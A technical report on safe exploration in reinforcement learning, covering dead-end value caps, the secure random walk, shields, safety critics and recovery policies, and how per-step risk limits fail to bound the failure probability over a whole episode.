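The last step holds because the sum of squares is smallest when all n probabilities are equal. The condition therefore guarantees that the agent avoids immediate failure and dead ends at least half the time when it has two actions, but only 4% of the time when it has 25. A policy reaches this limit if it chooses uniformly and every action has a danger of exactly 1 − 1/n. (The danger accumulated over a whole episode is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

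When actions are continuous, such as the angle of a steering wheel, the security condition may not restrict the policy. A policy that spreads its choices smoothly over a range gives every exact angle a probability of 0, which is within any cap. Killian and colleagues tested their method only with discrete actions, and suggest that it may need adapting for continuous ones.

Dividing the caps by their sum protects the agent better than the condition requires. In the example with ten dangerous treatments, each dangerous treatment has a cap of 0.1 and each safe one has a cap of 1, so the caps sum to 16. The resulting policy chooses a dangerous treatment one time in sixteen and leads to a dead end about 5.6% of the time, compared with 36% for a uniform choice. Both policies satisfy the condition, but the first is safer because it makes each probability proportional to its cap. A designer who only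 trims an existing policy to fit the caps does not get this extra safety.

A designer with many actions can also forbid every action whose value falls below a fixed threshold, an option the patent application describes. The risk allowed for any one action then doesn't depend on the number of actions, but the designer has to choose the threshold, and in some states it may forbid every action.

### The mirror rule for good outcomes

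Fatemi and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the probability of choosing promising actions, which corresponds to the cap on dangerous ones. The bound uses the rescue value Q_R*, the best achievable chance of success. If an action leads to a rescue state or to immediate success with probability at least λ, a policy that chooses each action with probability at least Q_R* will choose that action with probability at least λ.

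The proof is correct, but often no policy can follow the rule. If two treatments would each make recovery certain, both have a Q_R* of 1, and the rule requires the doctor to choose each of them every time. The rule can also be impossible to follow when no action makes recovery certain. The rescue values for running, walking and waiting are 0.3, 0.675 and 0.75, so the three minimum probabilities add up to 1.725, which is more than the 1 available.

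Combining the minimum with the cap is harder still. When every episode must end in success or failure, Q_R* equals 1 + Q_D*, so each action's minimum probability equals its maximum. A policy could then follow both rules only if these values added up to exactly 1 across the available actions. This problem did not affect the hospital study, which set no minimum probabilities for treatments.

### What the cap still offers

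Despite these limits, the cap is easy to use. The agent needs no model of its environment, and the designer doesn't have to choose λ or a penalty for failure. Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri also point out that designers can combine the cap with other exploration methods, because those methods guide which actions the agent tries and the cap only limits how often it tries each one.

The cap is strictest for actions that are certain to end in failure. Such an action has a Q_D* of −1 and a cap of 0, so an agent with exact values never takes it except in a dead end, where every action has a cap of 0 (a later section considers inexact values). This holds for any number of actions. It also holds when the caps add up to less than 1, because dividing 0 by their positive sum still gives 0.

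On the bridge on a calm day, going forward has a cap of 1 and each sideways step a cap of 0, so an agent that knows these values crosses on every attempt. But the caps rule out an action completely only if it is certain to end in failure. If an action fails 99% of the time even when the agent plays as safely as possible afterwards, its cap is 0.01, and the agent may still choose it once in a hundred visits to that state.

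## How does a capped agent explore, and what did it gain?

The simplest agent that uses the cap is the secure random walk. It starts by choosing actions uniformly at random and gradually gives up those that lead to failure. Fatemi explained the motivation in a talk that Abel (2019) summarised in the conference notes *icml 2019*. Most reinforcement-learning algorithms are guaranteed to find the best policy only if the agent keeps trying every action in every state, including dead ends.

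### The secure random walk, step by step

The agent keeps two tables, each with one entry for every pair of state and action. One holds the task values Q and the other the dead-end values Q_D. Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri give the procedure as pseudo-code, which amounts to the following steps:

1. Set every entry in both tables to 0, and choose a step size for each table, α for Q and α_D for Q_D.
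2. In state s, look up Q_D for every available action. If all the values are −1, choose an action uniformly at random. Otherwise choose each action with a probability proportional to 1 + Q_D(s,a).
3. Take the action, and observe the task reward r and the next state s′.
4. Update the dead-end table. The target is −1 if s′ is a failure state, and max_a′ Q_D(s′,a′) if it is not:

   Q_D(s,a) ← (1 − α_D) Q_D(s,a) + α_D × target

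5. Update the task table from the same experience with the ordinary Q-learning rule, using the reward r and the step size α.
6. Continue from s′, or begin a new episode if s′ is terminal, until the values converge.

Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri call the zero start a "presumption of innocence". Every action begins with a cap of 1, so all are equally likely. Suppose the bridge is so low that a sideways step lands on the ravine floor at once, and α_D is 0.5. After the agent steps left once, that action has a value of −0.5 and a cap of 0.5, while the other two caps are still 1. On its next visit to the same plank, the agent goes left with probability 0.5/2.5 = 0.2 instead of one third. After a second step left, the value is −0.75 and the probability drops to 0.11. On a high bridge, the negative value first has to propagate back through the states of the fall, so the agent must fall repeatedly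 before the value of the fatal step changes.

Starting every entry at 0 also lets the agent learn from failures before it has ever succeeded. On a long bridge, failures are all it has to learn from at first. If every entry started at −1, a failure would leave its entry unchanged. So would a safe step, because its target, copied from the next state, would also be −1. The table would change only once the agent reached the far bank by luck.

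With a step size below 1, the exception for states where every value is −1 matters little, because the learned values approach −1 without reaching it. In a dead end where all of them are close to −0.999, the formula already gives a nearly uniform choice.

Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri write that the cap applies even before the dead-end values have converged. But the equation behind this claim uses the full value of −1 for every dead end, and the table holds that value only after the agent has learned it. The policy therefore becomes secure only as the values become accurate. On its first visit to a plank, the agent steps off with probability two thirds, although the security condition requires a probability of zero.

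### Mixing exploration with greedy choices

An agent can follow the secure random walk throughout training and choose actions from the task table only afterwards, taking the highest-valued action in each state. Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri also describe a mixture in which the agent, at each step, draws its action from the secure random walk with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest task value. The designer can start with a large ε and reduce it as the agent learns.

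The cap doesn't apply to the greedy share of the choices. Take the earlier agent that could run, walk or wait. If running ranks highest in its task table and ε = 0.2, the agent runs 83.5% of the time, with 80% coming from greedy choices and 3.5% from the secure random walk. The 2021 condition allows it to run at most 40% of the time. A mixed policy can therefore break the condition even when its dead-end values are exact.

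Greedy choices can also slow learning. Until the agent has crossed the bridge once, every task value is 0, so if it breaks ties at random, its "greedy" moves are random too. The table below shows the effect on a calm ten-step bridge with three actions, for an agent that has perfect dead-end values but has never reached the reward.

| Share of exploration (ε) | Chance of going forward at each step | Chance of crossing in one attempt |
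|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | 100% |
| 0.8 | 0.87 | 24% |
| 0.6 | 0.73 | 4.5% |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.6% |
| 0.2 | 0.47 | 0.05% |

Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri tested the same five shares on a bridge of length 11. The agent learned fastest with ε = 1, when it never acted greedily during training.

### The bridge game

The researchers' main test was a game much like the bridge example in this report, with a single row of safe states and falls of random length. They varied the length of the bridge and measured how many episodes the agent needed before its values converged.

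They compared the secure random walk with three standard ways of exploring, each combined with ordinary Q-learning:

- An ε-greedy agent takes the action with the highest task value, except that with probability ε (here 0.1) it picks one uniformly at random.
- A Boltzmann agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/τ). A high "temperature" τ makes the choice more random.
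- A count-based agent favours states or actions that it has rarely tried.

On bridges of length 11, 13 and 15, these methods could need millions of episodes. The secure random walk ran on lengths 11, 15, 20 and 25, and at length 25 it converged in fewer than 3,000 episodes. Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri estimate that conventional Q-learning may need tens of millions of episodes.

The baselines did about as badly as chance would predict. If falling earns nothing, ε-greedy and Boltzmann agents behave like a uniform random walker until they first cross. With three actions, this walker crosses an 11-step bridge once in about 177,000 attempts, a 13-step bridge once in 1.6 million and a 15-step bridge once in 14 million. Counting visits does not necessarily help, because the states of a fall are also new to the agent, so a preference for novelty can draw it into the ravine as easily as along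 the bridge.

The difficulty grows much more slowly with length for the secure random walk. The agent first learns to stay on the first plank, which lets it reach the second more often, and so on. If ruling out the sideways steps takes about m falls per plank, a bridge of L planks takes about mL falls, whereas random crossing takes about 3ᴸ attempts. At length 25, the secure walk took fewer than 120 episodes per plank, while a random walker would need about 847 billion attempts to cross once.

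The game suits the method unusually well because every wrong action on the bridge is fatal, so the agent can find the right one by elimination. Most tasks also have actions that are harmless but useless. If the agent could step backwards safely, that step would have a cap of 1, the same as a forward step. After learning to avoid the edge, the agent would wander back and forth, taking 110 moves on average to cross ten steps. That is still a great improvement on 59,049 attempts, but the cap can't improve it further because it contains no information about where the reward is.

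Separating danger from reward does prevent a different failure, which Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) describe in *Go-Explore*. In Pitfall, an Atari game with few rewards and frequent small penalties, ordinary agents learn to stand still or move back and forth near the start, because almost anything else loses them points. A secure random walk gives equal probabilities to actions with equal dead-end values, so it keeps moving wherever moving is as safe as waiting.

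### Faster learning and fewer accidents are different results

Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri present the method as a way to save training time and reduce damage. One of their examples is a robot that learns to walk across a table and keeps falling off. The bridge game experiment directly supports the first aim, since it measured the number of episodes to convergence, but not how many of those episodes ended in a fall.

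The number of episodes limits the number of falls, because the agent can fall only once in each. At length 25 it fell fewer than 3,000 times before converging, and a baseline agent that needs millions of episodes would almost certainly fall far more often. But that reduction comes from ending training sooner. Most of the early episodes may still have ended in the ravine, since the agent has to fall to learn that falling is bad, and a robot's owner would not accept even 300 falls.

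An experiment on harm has to count failures, and *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) does so on a different bridge task, with a slippery surface. Q-learning entered unsafe states an average of 990.5 times over 1,500 episodes and found a near-optimal policy in only about half the runs. The study's safer agents were Bayesian, meaning they started with assumptions about how the environment behaves and revised them with experience. With one set of assumptions, the agent entered unsafe states only 0.5 times per run on average and learned a near-optimal policy within about 300 episodes, but with another set it crossed the bridge fewer than 30 times.

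Unlike the secure random walk, these agents started with assumptions that could indicate danger before they encountered it. An agent whose dead-end table starts at 0 has no such information, so a designer who wants fewer accidents from the first episode would have to supply prior knowledge, such as dead-end values learned earlier in a simulator.

### Neural networks and Montezuma's Revenge

In a video game the state is an image, and the agent rarely sees exactly the same one twice, so a table is impractical. Fatemi and colleagues therefore extended the method to neural networks.

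The algorithm relies on table entries starting at exactly 0 and staying between −1 and 0, which a network does not automatically guarantee. A network with random initial weights can output any small number, and an output below −1 would give a negative cap. A designer can fix these problems by setting the last layer's weights to zero, so that every output starts at 0, and clipping later outputs to the permitted range.

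The way a network generalises is harder to deal with. An update to a table changes one entry, but an update to a network also changes its outputs for similar images. An image of a character on the edge of a ledge differs by only a few pixels from one taken just after it has stepped off. When training lowers the values for the second image, it may also lower them for the first, where a safe move still exists. If all the actions on the ledge end up with a value of −0.9, each has a cap of 0.1, and dividing by the sum makes the choice uniform again. The agent then steps off as often as if it had learned nothing. To be useful, the network has to learn how the risks of actions in the same state differ, not only that the state is dangerous.

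Fatemi and colleagues tested the secure random walk against standard exploration methods on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player collects keys and treasure in a temple full of traps. According to Ecoffet and colleagues, an agent must take precise sequences of hundreds of actions between rewards. These long sequences, together with many opportunities to die, produce the bridge effect. The game also suits the method less well than the bridge game does, because many of its safe actions lead nowhere. An agent can learn to avoid the traps and still wander through the rooms without picking up a key.

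Other methods soon made much greater progress on the game. Before *Go-Explore*, standard agents such as DQN scored at most 2,500 points, and the best agents rewarded for novelty averaged about 11,500. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet et al., 2019) reported an average of 43,763, or 666,474 with some human knowledge about the game. Its follow-up, *First return, then explore* (2020), reports scores well above the human record of 1.2 million.

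Go-Explore deals with the danger of a long route differently. The program stores promising states that it has visited, returns to one of them without exploring on the way, and only then tries something new. This exploration can be simple, and Go-Explore used random actions for at most 100 frames at a time. On the ten-step bridge, a program that always restarted from its furthest plank would need about three tries per plank, or 30 in all, without learning anything about dead ends. However, it would need a reliable way to get back to that plank. Ecoffet and colleagues trained the program on a deterministic version of the game, in which it could return to a saved state exactly. A doctor can't return a patient to an earlier condition, so this solution is unavailable in the settings where dead ends matter most.

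Scores on Montezuma's Revenge are also weak evidence about exploration in general. *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (2021) retested four popular methods that reward novelty, using the same underlying agent on a wider range of Atari games. It concludes that too much attention to Montezuma's Revenge and differences in training conditions may have obscured the field's real rate of progress. In many earlier comparisons, nobody could tell whether a higher score came from the exploration method or from other changes to the agent. Results on the bridge game are easier to interpret because the cause of the baselines' failure is known, and the researchers could make that failure worse by lengthening the bridge.

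## Does restricting actions bound the chance of eventual failure?

The security cap limits the probability that an agent takes a risky action each time it visits a state. A robot's owner, though, cares about the chance that the robot fails at any point in an episode, which may last hundreds of steps. Neither the cap nor the more obvious rule of forbidding any action that looks too dangerous puts a useful limit on that chance.

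### A small risk taken many times

A hard threshold forbids every action whose Q_D is below −ε, where ε is the largest risk the designer will accept. With ε = 0.05, the agent cannot take an action with more than a 5% chance of eventual failure, assuming the safest behaviour afterwards. The security cap is less strict and allows an action with a 50% risk up to half the time.

Suppose a delivery robot works beside a stairwell. At each of 50 time steps, it can take a shortcut along the edge, with a 5% chance of falling, or keep to the wall, which carries no risk. A robot that survives one shortcut could keep to the wall from then on, so every shortcut has a Q_D* of −0.05 and the threshold permits it. But a robot that takes the shortcut every time has a 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%, chance of falling. It never breaks the rule, because Q_D* is calculated as if the robot will act as safely as possible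 from the next step on, even when it keeps taking the shortcut.

The cap does little better here. It allows the robot to take the shortcut up to 95% of the time, and a robot that takes it that often falls with probability 91%. If the robot instead divides each cap by the sum of the caps to get its action probabilities, as the secure random walk does, it takes the shortcut about half the time and falls with probability 71%.

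More generally, if a state offers one safe action and one with risk p, the cap lets the agent take the risky one with probability up to 1 − p. The maximum permitted risk per step is p(1 − p), which is largest at p = ½, where it equals ¼. An agent that faces a choice with p = ½ ten times and takes the risky action as often as the cap allows survives with probability 0.75¹⁰, or 5.6%.

The same problem affects "shields", programs that block or replace an agent's unsafe actions. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) gives an example with a 20% limit on the probability of failure over the whole episode. The agent faces an unavoidable 10% risk at the end and has two earlier chances to take an extra 10% risk. Taking one brings the total to 19%, which is within the limit, but taking both brings it to 27.1%. Whether the shield should allow the second risk therefore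 depends on whether the agent took the first, which a threshold based only on the present state can't account for.

### An exact account of the risk

The dead-end values are enough to track repeated risks. An action's extra risk can be defined as V_D*(s) − Q_D*(s,a), the amount by which the action raises the lowest achievable failure probability. This is 0 for the safest action in a state and 0.05 for each shortcut.

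By the Bellman equation, Q_D*(s_t,a_t) is the average of the reward r_D plus V_D*(s_t+1) over the possible next states. The extra risk at step t is therefore the average of

V_D*(s_t) − V_D*(s_t+1) − r_D

When we add this up over an episode, each V_D* cancels with the one from the step before, leaving only the values of the first and last states. The last state is terminal, so its value is 0. On average, the rewards add up to minus the failure probability. Hence, for any policy whose episodes end,

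P(failure) = −V_D*(s₀) + E[ Σ_t ( V_D*(s_t) − Q_D*(s_t,a_t) ) ]

The first term is the risk that no agent could have avoided from the starting state s₀. The second is the expected total of the extra risks that this agent took.

We can check this with the clumsy agent from the earlier example. It starts in a state with an unavoidable risk of 0.25. Running has a dead-end value of −0.7, so choosing it adds 0.45 to the risk. With probability 0.4, the agent then reaches state u, where it picks an action with a risk of 0.8 instead of 0.25, which adds 0.55. The total is 0.25 + 0.45 + 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.92, the same as the direct calculation. The delivery robot starts with no unavoidable risk and takes 18.5 shortcuts on average before it falls or finishes. Each shortcut adds 0.05, so the robot's total risk is also about 0.92.

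Applying the threshold separately at each step limits each term in the sum but not the number of terms. If each step adds at most η, T steps add at most ηT. For the robot, this bound is 50 × 0.05 = 2.5, which doesn't limit a probability because it is above 1. A threshold of 0.001 would limit the total to 5%, but the robot could then never take a shortcut.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) bases its interventions on this kind of difference, called an advantage, instead of on an action's total risk. This excludes danger that was present before the action, but the allowance per step still has to shrink as episodes get longer.

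### Zero tolerance

With ε = 0, an agent that starts in a state with a V_D* of 0 has no chance of failure, however long the episode lasts. At least one action in that state has a Q_D* of 0, and the threshold forbids every action with a negative value. A permitted action can't lead to failure or to a state with unavoidable risk, since either would make its value negative. The next state therefore also has a V_D* of 0, and the same reasoning applies at every later step. Heck and colleagues restate an older theorem that this rule is also as permissive as possible, in that it never interferes with a policy that is already certain to avoid failure.

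Many environments have no such starting state. If every forward step on a windy bridge carries a one-in-a-million chance of a fall, and the other actions are worse, a threshold of 0 forbids every action. The designer can instead permit only actions whose Q_D* equals V_D*(s), which add no risk beyond the minimum achievable from s. The failure probability is then exactly −V_D*(s₀), the lowest possible, but the agent can choose only among the safest actions in each state.

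In an environment without randomness, every exact value of Q_D* is either 0 or −1. The cap is therefore 1 for a safe action and 0 for a fatal one, which gives the same protection as a threshold of 0. The two rules differ, and the risks accumulate, only when the environment is random.

### Spending a budget

A designer who will accept some risk can limit the sum itself. The agent starts the episode with a budget b, pays the extra risk of each action it takes, and may not take an action that costs more than it has left. The safest action is free, so the agent always has a legal move. Its total spending never exceeds b, so the expected total can't exceed b either, and

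P(failure) ≤ −V_D*(s₀) + b

With b = 0.1, the delivery robot can take two shortcuts in its 50 steps, and it falls with probability 9.75%.

This rule is stricter than necessary because it counts risks in full even in situations that rarely arise. If the agent reaches a state in only one episode out of ten, a risk there adds only a tenth of its size to the overall failure probability. Heck and colleagues' "optimistic shield" therefore multiplies each extra risk by the probability of reaching that point. It lets the agent proceed until the total along its current path reaches the failure limit minus the unavoidable risk at the start.

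However, the optimistic shield checks each path separately, so the total probability of failure can exceed the designer's limit. Suppose the limit is 0.5 and chance sends the agent left or right with equal probability. On each side, the agent can choose between safety and certain failure. Choosing failure on the left contributes 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 to the total probability of failure, which is within the limit, and the same is true on the right. The shield therefore allows both choices, and an agent that chooses failure on whichever side it reaches always fails.

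Heck and colleagues prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is an environment in which no shield both makes every policy safe and leaves every safe policy unchanged. At the fork, the policy that fails only on the left and the one that fails only on the right are both within the limit. A shield that leaves both unchanged must also allow a policy that fails on both sides, because on each path that policy makes the same choices as one of the safe ones.

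The solution is to divide the budget among the branches in advance, even though this excludes some safe policies. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) pairs each state with an allowed failure probability. When the agent acts, it also assigns an allowed probability to each possible next state, and the average of these can't exceed the current one. At the fork it could assign 1 to the left and 0 to the right, or 0.5 to each. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the idea to transition probabilities that the designer knows only within a range, and applies the limit to the worst case. *ProSh* (2025) uses a similar budget without a known model, but its budget is for expected discounted cost and is only approximately consistent from step to step.

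*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses a simpler division, with a separate threshold ε_t for each step and a total of at most ε. Its system, RecReg, combines a task policy with a backup policy trained to be as safe as possible. At each step, RecReg takes the task policy's action if the probability of failure from taking it and then following the backup is below ε_t. Otherwise, it takes the backup's action. The paper's theorem bounds the failure probability for the whole episode by ε, provided that the backup's own failure probability at the start is below ε.

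The theorem as stated is too strong. The account above gives only a weaker bound, the starting risk plus the sum of the thresholds. For example, suppose ε is 0.1 and the threshold is 0.05 on each of two steps. On the first step the agent has only one action, which fails 9% of the time. On the second it can take a 4% risk or none. The starting risk is 9%, which is below ε, and the 4% action passes its threshold. But an agent that takes that action fails with probability 0.09 + 0.91 × 0.04, or about 12.6%, which is above ε. The theorem holds if the backup policy has no risk at the start.

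The division of ε among the steps also matters. Goodall and Belardinelli say that equal shares of ε/T are typically too conservative. They prefer a running budget. At each step, the agent deducts only the chance of an immediate violation, then rescales the rest on the assumption that it survived. This calculation is exact when a wrong step causes failure at once. But a step into a dead end has no chance of immediate violation, so the rule as they describe it deducts nothing. If the delivery robot teetered for a few steps before each fall, a budget just above 0.05 would never shrink, and the robot could again take all 50 shortcuts.

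On four small benchmark tasks with known transition probabilities, RecReg met the safety requirement to within experimental error. It also earned more reward than ProbShield, which divides risk among next states. On a bridge-crossing task that required 95% safety, RecReg was safe 100% of the time and ProbShield 97.8%. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute ProbShield's lower rewards to the number of choices it gives the agent, which grows with the number of actions and next states.

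### Learning the current policy's own risk

The agent can also avoid assuming perfect care by learning Q^π instead of Q_D*. The negative of Q^π is the probability of failure under the policy π that the agent is actually following. For a robot that always takes the shortcut, the first shortcut has a Q^π of −0.92, so a threshold of 0.05 blocks it.

In principle, this bounds the failure probability for the whole episode. The probability of failure from the initial state s₀ is the average of −Q^π(s₀,a) over the actions π might choose there. If none of these values exceeds ε, their average can't either.

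However, the values must describe the policy under the restriction, and the restriction changes the policy. Once the threshold blocks the shortcut, the robot walks along the wall, and the shortcut's value of −0.92 is out of date. If the robot relearns the values, taking the shortcut once and then walking along the wall has a value of −0.05. The threshold then permits the shortcut, the robot goes back to taking it every time, and the true value returns to −0.92.

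If the robot knows how many steps remain, a consistent solution exists. It takes the shortcut only on the last step, because also taking it on the step before would bring the total risk to 9.75%. If the walk has no fixed end, no consistent solution exists for a robot that takes every permitted shortcut. Permitting the shortcut makes an eventual fall certain, which violates the threshold. But if later shortcuts are forbidden, taking one now carries only a 5% risk, which the threshold allows.

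The current policy's values also reflect its mistakes, which can make an untrained agent too cautious. Zhang and colleagues compare such an agent to a learner driver who has gone off narrow roads several times, decides they are dangerous, and so never learns to drive on them.

### Safety critics for robots

Deep reinforcement-learning systems have used both kinds of value. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, train a neural network called a safety critic to predict the current policy's failures. Its output is positive, so a higher number means more danger:

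Q_safe(s,a) = 1 if s is a failure state, and otherwise γ_safe × E[ Q_safe(s′,a′) ], with a′ drawn from π

Unlike Q_D, Q_safe includes a discount, γ_safe, which the next section discusses. The agent first trains where failures are tolerable, such as in a simulator, and then learns a new task with the critic in place. A mask gives probability 0 to any action whose Q_safe is above ε and rescales the other probabilities. If the mask rules out every action the agent samples, the agent takes the one with the lowest predicted risk.

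Srinivasan and colleagues prove that the masked policy's discounted failure probability stays below ε. They assume that the critic is exact, that its training data cover everything the agent meets later, that every safe state offers a way to another safe state, and that any transition into a failure state has a probability of either 0 or more than ε. The last assumption rules out the delivery robot, whose 5% risk per step is above 0 but not above ε. It excludes the small, repeated risks that accumulate even though each one is within the threshold, so the theorem is close to the zero-tolerance case.

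The implementation also departs from the theory. The critic is meant to predict failures of the masked policy, but early in training it rejected most actions as unsafe, including harmless ones. The implementation therefore computes the critic's training targets with future actions from the unmasked policy, so its predictions partly describe behaviour that the mask prevents.

The critic still reduced accidents in simulation. On a task with a narrow bridge between two lava pits, the agent fell in only 1% of episodes while learning. A four-legged robot that had trained at 0.3 metres per second and then learned to run at 0.4 fell about 5% of the time, roughly a third as often as one without a critic. When a simulated hand learned to rotate a cube, the agent with the critic dropped it least often, but an unconstrained agent performed the task better. The agent also took more risk when the threshold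 was higher, walking around the lava pits at 0.05 and between them at 0.2.

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, add a second policy that takes over in danger. The task policy proposes an action, and the system applies this rule:

execute the task action if Q_risk(s,a) ≤ ε, and otherwise execute an action from the recovery policy

Q_risk has the same form as Q_safe but predicts failures of the combined policy. The critic and the recovery policy first train on recorded failures. The task policy then learns as if its proposals had caused whatever followed, including the recoveries. Without this relabelling, it rarely completed the task, because its training data didn't link its unsafe proposals to their results.

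Thananjeyan and colleagues measured the ratio of successes to failures during training. Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next-best method across six simulated tasks, and 3 times as high on a surgical robot that had to avoid obstacles. These results are evidence of a better trade-off between success and failure, but not of any limit on failure. They left formal guarantees to future work.

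They also found that the recovery policy was already in control in 83% to 86% of failures on a maze task, and in at least 95% on a task of pulling a block out from among others. They found this encouraging, since a system that detects danger can call a human for help. But it may also mean that the critic detected the danger too late, and neither a recovery policy nor a human can save an agent that has already entered a dead end. On the surgical robot, none of the failures happened under the recovery policy, so the critic had not detected the danger in any of them.

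### Judging actions by the safest policy

Zhang and colleagues kept Recovery RL's switching rule but trained the critic to predict failures of the recovery policy instead of the policy in use. As the recovery policy approaches the safest possible one, the critic's output approaches −Q_D*, apart from discounting. The risk given by Q_D* is never higher than that of the policy in use, so for a given threshold the agent has at least as much freedom as under Recovery RL.

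They prove that the rule keeps the agent out of all dead ends if the environment has no randomness, every dead end leads to failure within H steps, and the threshold is γ_safeᴴ. Without randomness, every state is either a dead end or one from which the agent can avoid failure with certainty, so there are no small risks to accumulate. With randomness, the method's greater freedom lets the agent take a permitted risk repeatedly.

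The tests used five simulated navigation tasks in which any collision with a hazard ended the episode. The table compares the method with Recovery RL and with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm run here without accounting for safety. Failure rates come from 500 test episodes after training.

| Task | Reward: SAC | Reward: Recovery RL | Reward: Zhang and colleagues | Failures: SAC | Failures: Recovery RL | Failures: Zhang and colleagues |
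|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StaticEnv | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 4.3% | 3.8% | 2.3% |
| DynamicEnv | 17.4 | 7.5 | 20.8 | 51.9% | 0% | 1.8% |
| PointGoal1 | 12.6 | 1.2 | 14.1 | 75.3% | 7.8% | 3.5% |
| CarGoal1 | 16.7 | 1.8 | 15.4 | 73.0% | 4.3% | 9.1% |
| DoggoGoal1 | 17.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 90.8% | 22.0% | 4.8% |

Judging actions by the safest policy removed much of Recovery RL's excess caution. On PointGoal1, the agent earned about twelve times as much reward as Recovery RL and failed less often. On CarGoal1, it earned more reward but failed about twice as often. Its failure rates of 2% to 9% are far below SAC's, but it still does not reliably avoid dead ends.

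Because the critic doesn't depend on the task policy, a designer can also add it to a policy that has already been trained. When added to a trained SAC agent on CarGoal1, it intervened on 33% of steps, and the agent still earned a reward of 8.2. Recovery RL's critic intervened on 61% of steps, and the agent earned almost no reward.

### Recovery without a danger value

*SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) uses a safe region set by the designer instead of a learned estimate of danger. The region is based on the height and tilt of a walking robot's body, and a fixed recovery controller takes over whenever the robot leaves it. The region starts small and grows during training. The learning algorithm, PPO, assumes that the policy chose every action, so SafeExplorer leaves the controller's actions out of the policy update but still counts the rewards that follow. It also trains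 the policy to imitate the controller, but only where a recovery succeeded.

In simulation this greatly reduced the number of falls during training:

| Robot | Falls with PPO | Falls with SafeExplorer | Reduction | Reduction including the controller's own training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,899 | 15.3 | 255-fold | 21.3-fold |
| Ant | 37,600 | 866 | 43-fold | 2.0-fold |
| Unitree Go1 | 17,458 | 830 | 21-fold | 2.8-fold |

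The last column counts the falls from training the recovery controller and assigns them all to a single run. The larger reductions apply only if a suitable controller already exists or if it can be reused many times.

Daneshmand and colleagues prove a bound on how much adding the controller can change the policy's reward, and they note that this does not bound falls. They also tested two algorithms that directly constrain the number of falls per episode, with a limit of 0.05. The algorithms met this limit only on HalfCheetah. On Go1, one of them averaged 0.96 falls per episode.

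Risk also accumulates over repeated rescues, because each one can fail. On Ant, 8.7% of the controller's interventions ended in a fall. If each had that chance independently, a robot that needed ten rescues would have about a 60% chance of falling. Daneshmand and colleagues recommend testing how often a controller succeeds before relying on it. On another simulated robot, Walker2D, weak controllers caused about three times as many falls as PPO had without recovery.

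## Why is there no discount, and what does a discount below one change?

The dead-end value function has no discount, so a failure counts fully however late it comes. The safety critics in Srinivasan et al., Thananjeyan et al. and Zhang et al. allow a discount below one. Discounting makes values easier to learn, but it can only understate the risk, especially for the slow failures that dead ends produce.

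### What a discounted value measures

Suppose an agent fails at step T, counting the action under evaluation as step 1. With a discount factor γ below 1, its return is −γᵀ⁻¹ instead of −1. Averaging over everything that could happen gives

−Q_γ(s,a) = P(failure at step 1) + γ P(failure at step 2) + γ² P(failure at step 3) + …

The discounted sum −Q_γ is still a probability, but it is now the chance that the agent fails before a random clock stops the episode. The clock stops with probability 1 − γ after each step, so it is still running at step T with probability γᵀ⁻¹. With γ = 0.99, it runs for 100 steps on average.

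The clock can prevent a failure but never cause one, so −Q_γ can't exceed the chance of eventual failure. This remains true when the agent acts as safely as possible, and the cap 1 + Q_γ is therefore never stricter than 1 + Q_D*. It can be much looser, as these examples with γ = 0.99 show:

| What follows the action | True risk | Discounted risk | Cap from the discounted risk | Limit from the security condition |
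|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain failure at step 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Certain failure at step 100 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0 |
| Certain failure at step 300 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Failure at step 1 with probability 0.5, otherwise safety | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With a discount below one, an action that dooms the agent to fail 100 steps later is penalized less than one that it survives half the time. Immediate failure keeps its full weight, so the discounted cap still enforces the security condition for immediate failure but weakens it for dead ends.

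Discounting can also change which action looks safest. Certain failure at step 200 has a discounted risk of 0.14, so an agent minimising discounted risk would choose it over an action with a 30% chance of immediate failure and no risk afterwards, even though the second action would probably avoid failure altogether.

Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri require γ = 1 for the dead-end values, but one passage of their patent application seems to fit a discounted value better. In that passage, transitions into dead ends acquire rewards between −1 and 0, depending on the length of the fall. Without a discount, every dead end has a value of −1 regardless of length.

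### Correcting for a known horizon

A designer may know that any failure must come within H steps of the action. The discount then multiplies each failure's weight by at least γᴴ⁻¹, which gives bounds on both sides:

−Q_γ(s,a) ≤ −Q_D*(s,a) ≤ −Q_γ(s,a) / γᴴ⁻¹

Dividing the discounted risk by γᴴ⁻¹ therefore never understates the danger, and a cap based on the result satisfies the security condition. With γ = 0.99 and H = 100, the divisor is 0.37, and certain failure at step 100 correctly becomes a risk of 1. But the 50% chance of immediate failure becomes 1.35, which the designer must cut to 1. The cap then forbids an action that the agent survives half the time, because the correction treats every failure as if it came at the last step. A discount closer to 1 reduces this problem. With γ = 0.9999, a failure at step 100 keeps 99% of its weight, and the two bounds are nearly equal.

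Lowering the threshold is another way to correct for the horizon. Zhang and colleagues' threshold of γ_safeᴴ does this for environments without randomness, where every safe action has a discounted risk of 0. It can fail in a random environment. Suppose an action leads to safety with probability 0.1 and otherwise to a dead end where death comes after exactly 100 steps. With γ_safe = 0.99, the action's discounted risk is 0.9 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 0.33. This is below the threshold of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 0.37, so the rule permits the action.

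Neither correction works if falls have no longest possible length, as on LifeGate, where each step of the fall may leave the agent in place. If every step ends the fall with probability q, the discounted risk of the dead end is

q / [1 − γ(1 − q)]

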